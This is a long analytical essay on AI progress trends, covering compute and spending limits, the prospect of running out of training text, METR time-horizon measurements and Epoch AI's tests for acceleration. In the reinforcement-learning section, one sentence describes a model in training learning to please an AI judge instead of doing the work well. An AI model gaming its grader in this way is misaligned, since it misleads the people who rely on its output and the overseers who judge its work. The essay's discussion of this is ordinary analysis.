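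Ord's remaining worry is the cost of inference. He found that longer reasoning accounted for most of the early gains from reasoning models, and a model that writes 30 times as much before answering costs about 30 times as much to run. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined inference costs on METR's tasks and concluded that most recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable inference scaling. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, falling prices offset a 30-fold increase in cost in about 19 months.

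Progress has continued since Ord wrote. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in his comparison, scores 150 on the ECI, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe that score as above the trend for reasoning models. This doesn't refute Ord, who left room for a jump or two, but it makes it less likely that RL's early exhaustion has slowed AI as a whole.

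### Can the inputs keep growing?

Compute is the best-measured input, and its growth has already slowed. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published in October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

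The leading AI companies have grown faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026.

AI companies can't increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows for long. If a company had a tenth of the world's AI compute and grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would own all of it in just under five years. Two such companies would together own all of it in less than three and a half. Their growth would then have to slow to the rate of the world total, unless that total began to grow faster.

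Money sets a limit on a similar timescale, since four more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's spending to about $10 trillion a year. The cloud companies that build most of the data centres are already stretched financially. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow or sell shares to spend more, but then they depend on investors' continued confidence.

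Power is harder to buy quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extended past growth to 2030 and found that the leading system would need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts, about as much as nine large nuclear reactors produce. Epoch AI puts Amazon's New Carlisle data centre for Anthropic, one of the largest, at 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion. Increasing power eightfold at a single site by 2030 would be very difficult, but developers could spread the work over several sites. Construction has kept up so far. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

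Chip production also has bottlenecks. Epoch AI found that in 2025 these were advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and fast memory, rather than the processors themselves. Such shortages usually ease once manufacturers build more factories, but that takes years.

Customers also compete with researchers for chips. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A company short of chips has to choose between serving customers, who pay for the next data centre, and training the next model. Newer hardware eases the shortage somewhat. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than its raw computing capacity.

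The leading companies' compute growth therefore seems likely to fall from fourfold to about 2.5-fold a year within the next few years. Growth could fall much further if investors lost confidence. If spending levelled off, compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, perhaps 1.4-fold a year at the pace of Moore's law.

### What slower compute growth would do to progress

Suppose that each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same amount. If compute grows h-fold a year and methods improve a-fold, the pace of progress is proportional to

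ln(h × a) = ln h + ln a

If compute grows fourfold a year and better methods are assumed to give a further sixfold gain, the pace of progress is proportional to ln 24, or 3.18. If compute growth falls to 2.5-fold, that figure becomes ln 15, or 2.71, which is only 15 percent lower. A time horizon that doubled every four months would then double every 4.7 months.

The effect is small because logarithms compress the difference between 4 and 2.5, and because methods, which supply more than half of the progress, keep improving at the same rate. The result isn't very sensitive to the assumed sixfold gain. With Ord's threefold figure, the pace drops by 19 percent.

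It is much more sensitive to the assumption that methods improve at the same speed however much compute researchers have. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To test one way the assumption could fail, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model, removed improvements such as newer activation functions one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes saved less than half of the compute. The combined gain at small scale was only about eightfold, even with the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models.

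They explain most of the difference by the growth of compute itself. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at an easy target for the loss but 29-fold at a harder one, which takes more compute to reach. This happens when two methods have different exponents in their scaling laws. If the reducible loss falls as C^(−p) with the old method and as C^(−q) with the new one, the new method's advantage grows in proportion to

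C^(1 − p/q)

With exponents of 0.07 and 0.10, for example, a thousand times more compute makes the advantage about eight times larger, even without new ideas.

When extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, the gain from switching to transformers was about 350-fold. Dividing compute better between model size and data, as the Chinchilla study recommended, added another 3.7-fold gain. Together, these two changes account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. They conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow progress in methods too.

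The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, so the estimates for 2023 extrapolate very far, and small errors in the exponents would change them a lot. The analysis also ends in 2023 and leaves out RL. There is no particular reason to think 88 percent is the right share for today's methods, but it gives an idea of how much the assumption matters. The table starts from a doubling time of four months at fourfold compute growth. It assumes that the compute-dependent part of the gains is proportional to the growth in the logarithm of compute.

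| Gains from better methods | Doubling time with compute growing 2.5-fold a year | 1.4-fold a year | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold a year, independent of compute | 4.7 months | 6.0 months | 7.1 months |
| Threefold a year, independent of compute | 4.9 months | 6.9 months | 9.0 months |
| Sixfold at first, 88 percent dependent on compute | 5.8 months | 13.6 months | 59 months |
| Sixfold at first, wholly dependent on compute | 6.1 months | 16.5 months | No progress |

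At 2.5-fold growth, the range of doubling times is fairly narrow, and all of them are shorter than the pre-2024 doubling time of about seven months. The assumptions matter far more if spending levels off, when time horizons might double every six months or only every year and a half.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought says he thinks the effect that Gundlach and colleagues describe is small in practice. He argues that AI companies probably test new methods against their own recent models every few months, and that compute grows too little in that time to inflate the measured gain by much. His hypothetical example is a method that saves 10 percent at small scale and makes training four times as efficient with 100,000 times the compute. If compute grows fourfold each year, that method's advantage would rise by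 about 17 percent a year, a minor part of a several-fold yearly gain. He adds that nobody can settle the matter until companies publish their measurements.

Compute also affects methods independently of scaling exponents, because researchers need it to test their ideas. This need is distinct from the compute used in a single training run. Describing Anthropic's work, Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better methods, 机器之心 reports. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that moved the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, from 2025, took five times that. (The strongest Claude models may be exceptions, as a commenter notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).) Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run. He still calls compute perhaps the most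 important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL use so much of it.

A limit on the size of training runs might therefore do little to slow progress, while a shortage of chips for research could do a lot. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this in which

progress in methods ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

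With labour held constant, fourfold growth in research compute should make methods improve 87 percent faster each year. If methods have instead improved at a roughly steady rate, ideas must have been getting harder to find at a pace that cancelled out the extra compute, as happened with chips.

In that case, if compute growth fell to 2.5-fold, methods would at first improve almost as fast as before. The rate of improvement would then decline towards two thirds of its old value, with about half of the fall coming in the first 15 months. The doubling time of the time horizon would lengthen from 4.7 months towards 6.1, unless AI systems supplied enough extra research labour to make up for the slower compute growth.

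## Will a shortage of data slow progress?

Language models learn mostly from human-written text, and people write new text far more slowly than companies add computing power. Many forecasters therefore expect AI to reach a data wall, the point at which there is no longer enough new human-written text for training. Unlike a chip shortage, a text shortage could not be ended by building more factories.

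### The argument for a data wall

1. A larger training run needs more text.
2. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, so the text needed doubles every year.
3. The stock of human text grows by only a few percent a year.
4. Demand must therefore catch up with the stock.
5. After that, each increase in compute improves pretraining by less.
6. So AI progress slows.

The first step rests on DeepMind's Chinchilla study. It found that a given amount of compute goes furthest when developers train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Tokens are the words and pieces of words into which developers cut text, and parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the best amount of text for a run of C operations is

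tokens = √(20C/6)

The text needed for training grows with the square root of compute, so a fourfold rise in compute calls for only twice as much text. Even so, the supply of text can't keep up. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that web data grows roughly linearly while compute grows exponentially, and that good code, mathematics, medical text and most languages other than English are already scarce.

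### When would the text run out?

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that good text would run out almost immediately, but a 2024 revision gave a later date.

| | 2022 version | 2024 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Text counted | High-quality text, such as books, papers and filtered web pages | Public text on the indexed web |
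| Estimated stock | 9 trillion words (4.6 to 17 trillion) | 510 trillion tokens (130 to 2,100 trillion) |
| Growth of the largest training sets | More than 50 percent a year | 2.4-fold a year |
| Stock used up | Probably before 2026 | About 2028 (2026 to 2032) |

For the first version, they looked at the contents of three well-known training sets. About half was web text, and most of the rest was books, scientific papers, code and news. They estimated how much text digitized books, papers and public code contain, and assumed that these would make up 30 to 50 percent of a larger set of the same kind. That put the larger set at 9 trillion words. The largest training sets at the time already held 2 trillion.

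The revision counted far more of the web, because researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can work as well as curated sources. It also allowed for training on the same text several times. Demand turned out to be growing faster than the first version had assumed, but the larger stock outweighed this. (Stanford's AI Index for 2025 put the growth of training sets higher still, at one doubling every eight months, according to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026).)

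A rough calculation gives the same date. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, and the revision put the effective stock at around 400 trillion. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, they will go from the first figure to the second in a little under four years. Uncertainty about the stock matters less than it seems to, because at that rate training sets would grow from the low end of the range, 130 trillion tokens, to the high end, 2,100 trillion, in about three years.

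The size of training runs matters more. The revision assumed that the first run to use all the text would take about 5 × 10^28 operations, 100 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Under the formula, a run of 10^26 operations, more than most of 2026's Claude models took, should use only 18 trillion tokens.

Companies often use more text than the formula recommends, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that using five times as many tokens per parameter would bring the date forward by a year. Frontier models may use up to 100 times the recommended ratio, according to Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). At that upper limit, a run of 10^26 operations would use about 180 trillion tokens, a little under half of the effective stock. Text is getting scarce, but a company that gets better results without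 larger training runs can delay running out of text for years.

Sutskever's December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, made the argument widely known. He spoke of "peak data" and compared training text to fossil fuel. He didn't predict an end to progress, and he suggested AI agents, synthetic data and longer reasoning as possible next steps. Later warnings often repeat one estimate, so they add little independent evidence. The website Data Stewards reports a range of 2026 to 2032 from Stanford's AI Index. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, gives the same range and credits Epoch AI.

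### What would happen at the wall?

Pretraining wouldn't stop when the text ran out, because developers could still train larger models on the same text. In the Chinchilla study's formula, the reducible loss has one part that shrinks with the number of parameters N and another that shrinks with the number of tokens D:

reducible loss = A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

If D can't grow, extra compute reduces only the first part. The table starts from a training run that splits its compute optimally and has just used all the available text.

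| Increase in compute | Cut in reducible loss if text keeps growing | Cut if text stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| First tenfold | 30% | 25% |
| Second tenfold | 30% | 15% |
| Third tenfold | 30% | 8% |

If compute grows fourfold a year, it increases tenfold about every 20 months. A data shortage would hardly matter for the first year or so, but within about three years it would cut the gains from extra compute by half or more. Companies that now train small models on a lot of text could delay the shortage by switching to larger models, though these would cost more to run.

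These figures assume that developers do nothing else about the shortage. In practice, they are trying several things at once.

### Using the same text again

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured what repeated text is worth in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained many models with limited text and fitted a formula in which each repeat adds less than the one before:

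effective text = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

Here U is the amount of distinct text and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, so they are almost as good as having four times as much distinct text. Sixteen passes are worth about 11 times the original, and further passes can never raise this above about 16 times. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that adding computer code to ordinary text could double the effective amount of data again.

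Training on the same text four times would delay the shortage by about 18 months if demand for data grew 2.4-fold a year. But the 2024 revision already includes some gain from repetition, so adding the full 18 months to its projected date would count that gain twice. Researchers are still studying how the value of repeated text depends on the model and the training method, as in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026).

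Repetition also limits how strictly developers can filter their data. If a developer keeps only the best few percent of the web, a large model has to train on it dozens of times. Patel and Han point to evidence that this works less well than using a bigger dataset of lower average quality.

### How much has better data contributed?

Villalobos and colleagues didn't expect much from filtering. They cited one study in which choosing the text carefully helped about as much as having 20 percent more of it. Patel and Han's experiment suggests that several years of such improvements can add up to much more.

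For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The collections start with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They end with Ultra-FineWeb, which draws on the whole web and uses a trained classifier to select pages likely to improve a model. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of these recipes and collections, using up to 10^19 operations. Losses on different text aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

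At 10^19 operations, the improvements in data had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and the improvements in models had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. The combined gain was 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year, and data supplied about two thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. Adding the separate effects of data and models explained 88 percent of the variation in scores, so the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, and better data helped old models about as much as new ones.

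However, a run of 10^19 operations is ten million times smaller than one of 10^26. By the Chinchilla rule, it needs only about 6 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contained in 2019. Therefore, although the experiment can show how much a small model gains from better text, it can't show what happens when there isn't enough text to train a large one.

The relative contributions of data and models may also change with scale. Patel and Han suggest that small models gain more from clean text because they have little capacity to spare for junk text. Many improvements in model design mattered mainly because they let developers train much larger models without training failing, a benefit that a small experiment can't capture. Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of transformers grew with compute, which is another reason to expect models to contribute more than 3.7-fold at the frontier.

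The result still partly supports the data-wall argument. If better data drove much of the progress in pretraining, that progress could stall once developers had collected most of the available text and filtered it well. Patel and Han say this depends on whether synthetic data can enlarge the supply, which they didn't test. They say they have no particular reason to expect a stall. They also cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could speed up work on data, since much of that work consists of training models on different text and comparing the results.

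### Making new data or finding it elsewhere

OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. That is close to Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. It is less certain that this text is useful for training. In some experiments, models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models produced increasingly uniform and unrealistic text. Mixing in human writing reduces the problem.

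According to besthub.dev's *2026 AI Index*, Stanford's AI Index for 2026 concludes that purely synthetic text can't yet replace human text in pretraining, but that mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the world's images and videos aren't plentiful enough to prevent a data shortage. There is far more scientific data, such as genome sequences, but nobody knows how much it would help a model with language or reasoning.

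Private text could add more data. Social networks and messaging services each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens, by the same estimate. Using all of it would delay the shortage by only about 18 months and would violate the privacy of billions of people. The text is also lower in quality than web text, and several competing companies control it.

### Training on problems with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning avoids the shortage in a different way. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Developers need problems and a way to check the answers, but not human-written solutions. Computers can check many mathematical answers and run tests on software, so a single problem can produce thousands of useful attempts.

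OpenAI's o3 outscored GPT-4.5 despite having a higher pretraining loss. It also beat GPT-4o by 22 points, though the two models had roughly the same pretraining loss. Much of that 22-point gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. This is the best evidence that a slowdown in pretraining need not slow AI progress overall.

But reinforcement learning has its own data problem, because someone has to supply suitable tasks. A model learns little from problems it always solves or never solves, so developers need harder ones as models improve. Developers also have to grade the answers, and no program can reliably check whether a business strategy is wise or a novel is good. They can use another model as the judge, but the model in training may then learn to produce what the judge rates highly instead of doing the work well.

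### Has the shortage slowed AI so far?

In November 2026, a panel of 12 experts published the latest report of AI100, a Stanford study of AI published every five years. The panel judged that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for frontier models costs too much, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. The panel expects progress to depend more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

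The panel made this judgement about one way of improving AI and didn't extend it to AI as a whole. It also concluded that the next five years should surprise us as much as the last five if the current pace continues, according to Smith's *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026). The panel had reason to be careful about predicting limits, because experts in 2021 underestimated how far scaling would go, according to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the announcement of a talk by the panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge.

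The record since then is consistent with a data shortage that changed how companies train models more than it slowed progress. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat from 2023 to 2025 and then fell quickly, but forum commenter gw (2026) attributes the flat period to the company's failure to scale up pretraining, not to a lack of text, in *gw's Shortform*. METR's time horizons grew especially fast from 2024 on, as companies turned to reinforcement learning. The shortage of text may have made reinforcement learning more attractive, but its cheap early gains would have been reason enough to use it.

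The effect may be stronger in fields where good text is scarce and answers are hard to check. 姚 says public web text covers medicine, law and precision manufacturing poorly. Companies can pay experts to fill such gaps, and the market is growing quickly. 姚 reports that revenue at Snorkel AI, which sells specialized training data, rose 18-fold in a year.

Paying people to write enough text to replace the web as a source of training data would be far harder. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Expert-made data can help most where a modest amount makes a difference, so AI may improve more slowly in fields that depend on it than in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers.

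## Has AI progress slowed, held steady or sped up since 2023?

Most measures of AI capability began to rise faster in 2024, and none has clearly returned to its earlier pace. The speed-up is best documented in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Evidence about other kinds of work is more limited, and the apparent size of the speed-up depends heavily on the choice of scale.

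### How the time horizon estimates changed

When METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, it estimated a doubling time of about seven months. It noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, but the evidence came from only a handful of models.

In August 2025, after the release of GPT-5, ryan_greenblatt (2025) concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress on software tasks was probably somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps. He estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. He had seen fairly good arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August, but METR measured GPT-5's at a little over two hours.

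METR revised its task set in January 2026, adding 73 tasks and removing 15. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. The table gives the doubling times in days on the old and new sets, with 95 percent confidence intervals where METR reports them.

| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
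| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Part of the faster growth therefore came from the new tasks. On the new set, the original GPT-4's horizon fell by 35 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. Between these two models, the horizon doubled 4.7 times when measured on the old tasks and 5.9 times on the new tasks, about a quarter more. METR considers the new set an improvement, but says that METR had no rigid rule for choosing tasks and that the mix of difficulty has probably shifted slightly. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated how long people would take on the rest.

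The results became more sensitive to the method of analysis as models began to pass most of the tasks. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. That is at most a third of a doubling, so it hardly affects a trend that spans many doublings.

Errors that grow with task length could matter more. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent, with little effect on the doubling time. But he couldn't test whether METR's stronger contractors tended to attempt the harder tasks. If they did, the measured times for hard tasks are too short compared with those for easy ones, and horizons have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

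### Are all doublings equally hard?

Doubling the time horizon doesn't always take the same improvement in AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. A slightly better model can therefore have a much longer horizon in this range, and extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

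This could explain part of the speed-up in 2024. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had a horizon of about an hour, and most of that increase was in the easy range.

But growth stayed fast after models left that range. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, released almost a year later, the horizon rose from one hour to about 12, doubling every 3.2 months. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon is at the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, the doubling time was 4.7 months.

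A task's length is only a rough guide to its difficulty. METR reports that among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The November 2026 update

In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues addressed this in the November update by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

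A rough calculation supports that figure. Going from GPT-5's 214 minutes to a 40-hour week requires about 3.5 doublings, which would take just over a year at 3.6 months each and two years at seven months each. GPT-5 had come out 15 months before the update.

The new doubling time is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days METR estimated in January. This isn't good evidence of a slowdown, because the two figures come from different tasks and different models. The January revision alone moved the estimate by 20 days.

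Models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. In one, they designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that results are improving even on these tasks. METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

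These results show that AI performs worse on such tasks, but they can't show whether it is also improving more slowly. Two verbal ratings a year apart aren't enough to measure a rate of progress, let alone a change in that rate. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on tasks without checkable answers to remain hard to establish.

### Does the speed-up extend to real work?

Figures from inside AI companies are the best reason to doubt that benchmark scores reflect progress on real work. Naam used the leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to project a time horizon (the length of task AI can complete) of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success for September 2026. That projection was 133 times OpenAI's own figure for its internal work, which works out to about 12 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than such projections implied.

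This is a bigger concern than the low level for people who extend the trend line, because it concerns the rate of progress. But it covers only four months at one company. The 80 percent threshold is also very demanding if some tasks are impossible, for instance when an employee's request leaves out something essential. If 15 percent of tasks are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach the threshold.

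There is also a gap between passing an automatic check and passing human review. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which models fix problems in real software. METR's *Notes*, a collection of short research updates, reported in March 2026 that the people who maintain that software would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the benchmark's tests. A rising score on such a benchmark probably still means that models are improving, but it exaggerates how much of their work is ready to use.

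### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Anyone can find a bend in a chart after looking at it, as Christiano showed with artificial GNP series. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reduces this problem by judging each curve on how well it predicts later models. The analysis covers four measures:

- the ECI;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon;
- an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks;
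- an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One is a straight line, which means a constant pace. Another uses separate straight lines for reasoning models and for other models, and a third allows one bend, at whatever date fits the data best. The other five speed up continuously, ranging from a curve that bends only slightly to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

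For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted all eight curves only to models released up to June 2024 and measured how well the curves predicted later models. It then added the next model and repeated the process. It chose in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. Because more frequent releases can make progress look faster, it also ran the comparison on daily values interpolated between record-setting models. It tested how secure each ranking was by leaving out single models, or blocks of days, and checking whether a different curve came out best.

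Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across those three. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models had.

The exact growth rate remains uncertain because several accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well as the separate lines did. The choice between them matters for forecasts because the separate lines imply that AI has moved to a faster but steady pace, while the accelerating curves imply that the pace will keep rising.

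WeirdML showed no acceleration, and the single straight line predicted it best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Companies haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions, so the steady pace may mean that the speed-up is strongest on the kinds of tasks developers train for. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in pace.

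The method has two limitations that favour a finding of acceleration. First, Epoch AI chose its curves in 2026, when reasoning models were already known to have done well, so testing on later data doesn't completely remove the advantage of hindsight. Second, none of the eight curves levels off. Only the two that allow a change of slope could show a slowdown, and only as a single change from one steady pace to another.

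The three measures that show acceleration also include many of the same models and consist largely of mathematics and programming tasks, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with time horizons of very different lengths. But steady exponential growth doesn't show that the growth rate has risen.

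### ECI scores since 2024

The ECI has kept climbing at the faster pace. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) scores 174. That is about 18 points a year between the first two models and 19 between the last two. The difference is too small to mean much, but a return to the earlier trend would have been easy to see. If the pace had halved after GPT-5, the best model would have scored about 161 by November 2026.

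Evidence from inside the leading companies also suggests faster progress. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen more quickly since February 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

### Ratings by experienced workers

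The broadest evidence on ordinary work comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation, choosing ones that involve text and in which AI could save time. People with experience of the work rated answers from 41 models. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

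On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from about 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. Progress in this period wasn't confined to mathematics and programming, but 15 months is too short to show whether it sped up.

Mertens and colleagues use the same ratings to describe this improvement in two ways. Success rates rose by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year. The length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, or about 22-fold a year, which is faster than any of METR's estimates.

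They differ so much because longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models. Success rates were about 7 points lower on tasks ten times as long, so a newer model that did slightly better than an older one on tasks of the same length could match the older one's success rate on far longer tasks.

We can work this out using log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A tenfold increase in length lowers the log-odds by 0.27, so doubling the length lowers them by 0.27 × 0.301, or 0.081. If newer models make up that amount every 2.7 months, their log-odds rise by about 0.36 in a year. That is about 8 percentage points when the success rate is between 60 and 70 percent.

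On METR's tasks, a tenfold increase in length lowers the log-odds of success by about 2, roughly seven times as much as in the data behind the 2.7-month figure. With METR's slope, the same yearly gain of 0.36 in log-odds would lengthen the tasks AI can complete by only about 50 percent a year, doubling their length roughly every 20 months. The 2.7-month figure is therefore little independent evidence for METR's similar figure.

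Mertens and colleagues expect that if this pace continues, success rates will reach 88 to 97 percent by 2030, depending on task length. They regard this as a fast scenario, because limits on computing power or on new methods could slow progress. Even in that scenario, the yearly gains in percentage points will shrink as success rates approach 100 percent.

### Counting discoveries

Records of discoveries avoid some of these problems because nobody designed them to compare AI models. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery.

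AI can produce a burst of discoveries while improving at a steady rate. If many famous problems in mathematics are about equally hard, a steadily improving AI will solve almost none of them until it is capable enough, and then many in quick succession. Spending more on famous problems would also raise the rate of new solutions. Any fixed list of famous problems eventually runs out, so that rate has to fall at some point even if AI keeps improving as fast as before.

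### How the choice of scale misleads both sides

Tests with a maximum score can make progress appear to slow in the same way. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) infers diminishing returns from results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. Yearly gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly research and development spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion.

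A model that goes from 48 to 64.1 percent on a test gains 16.1 points, and one that goes from 88.4 to 92 percent gains only 3.6, but both eliminate 31 percent of their errors. Only a harder test could show whether ability, as well as scores, had begun to improve more slowly.

El Louadi also presents a smooth line of falling loss from 2012 to 2025 as evidence that progress never accelerated. But El Louadi calculated those losses instead of measuring them, using the growth in training compute and the 2020 scaling law, which leaves out any gain from better methods. The line could bend only if compute growth changed, so it can't show whether reasoning models made progress faster.

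People who expect very fast progress make the opposite mistake when they describe future AI as thousands of times "more capable". Ratios make sense only on a scale with a true zero, which the ECI lacks. Epoch AI changed GPT-5's score from 2.7 to 150 just by rescaling the index.

A time horizon a thousand times as long doesn't mean a thousand times the ability, even though time horizons have a zero point. On the worker-rated tasks, if the length of task that a model completes 60 percent of the time grew a thousandfold, its success rate on tasks of the original length would rise only from 60 to about 77 percent.

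The same time horizons can also look steady or explosive depending on the scale of the axis. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours, and Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later, had one of about 12 hours. On a linear axis, that increase is larger than the whole increase from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic axis, it is 1.2 doublings, compared with 13 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5.

The logarithmic axis shows more clearly whether the doubling time has changed, but it doesn't measure ability directly either. METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours, so a model that passes a somewhat larger share of them gets a horizon several times as long. The ECI's more even steps depend on Epoch AI's assumption that scores on every benchmark follow S-curves of the same basic shape. Researchers also tend to build new benchmarks that distinguish between current models, so a change in the tests can look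 like a change in the pace of AI progress.

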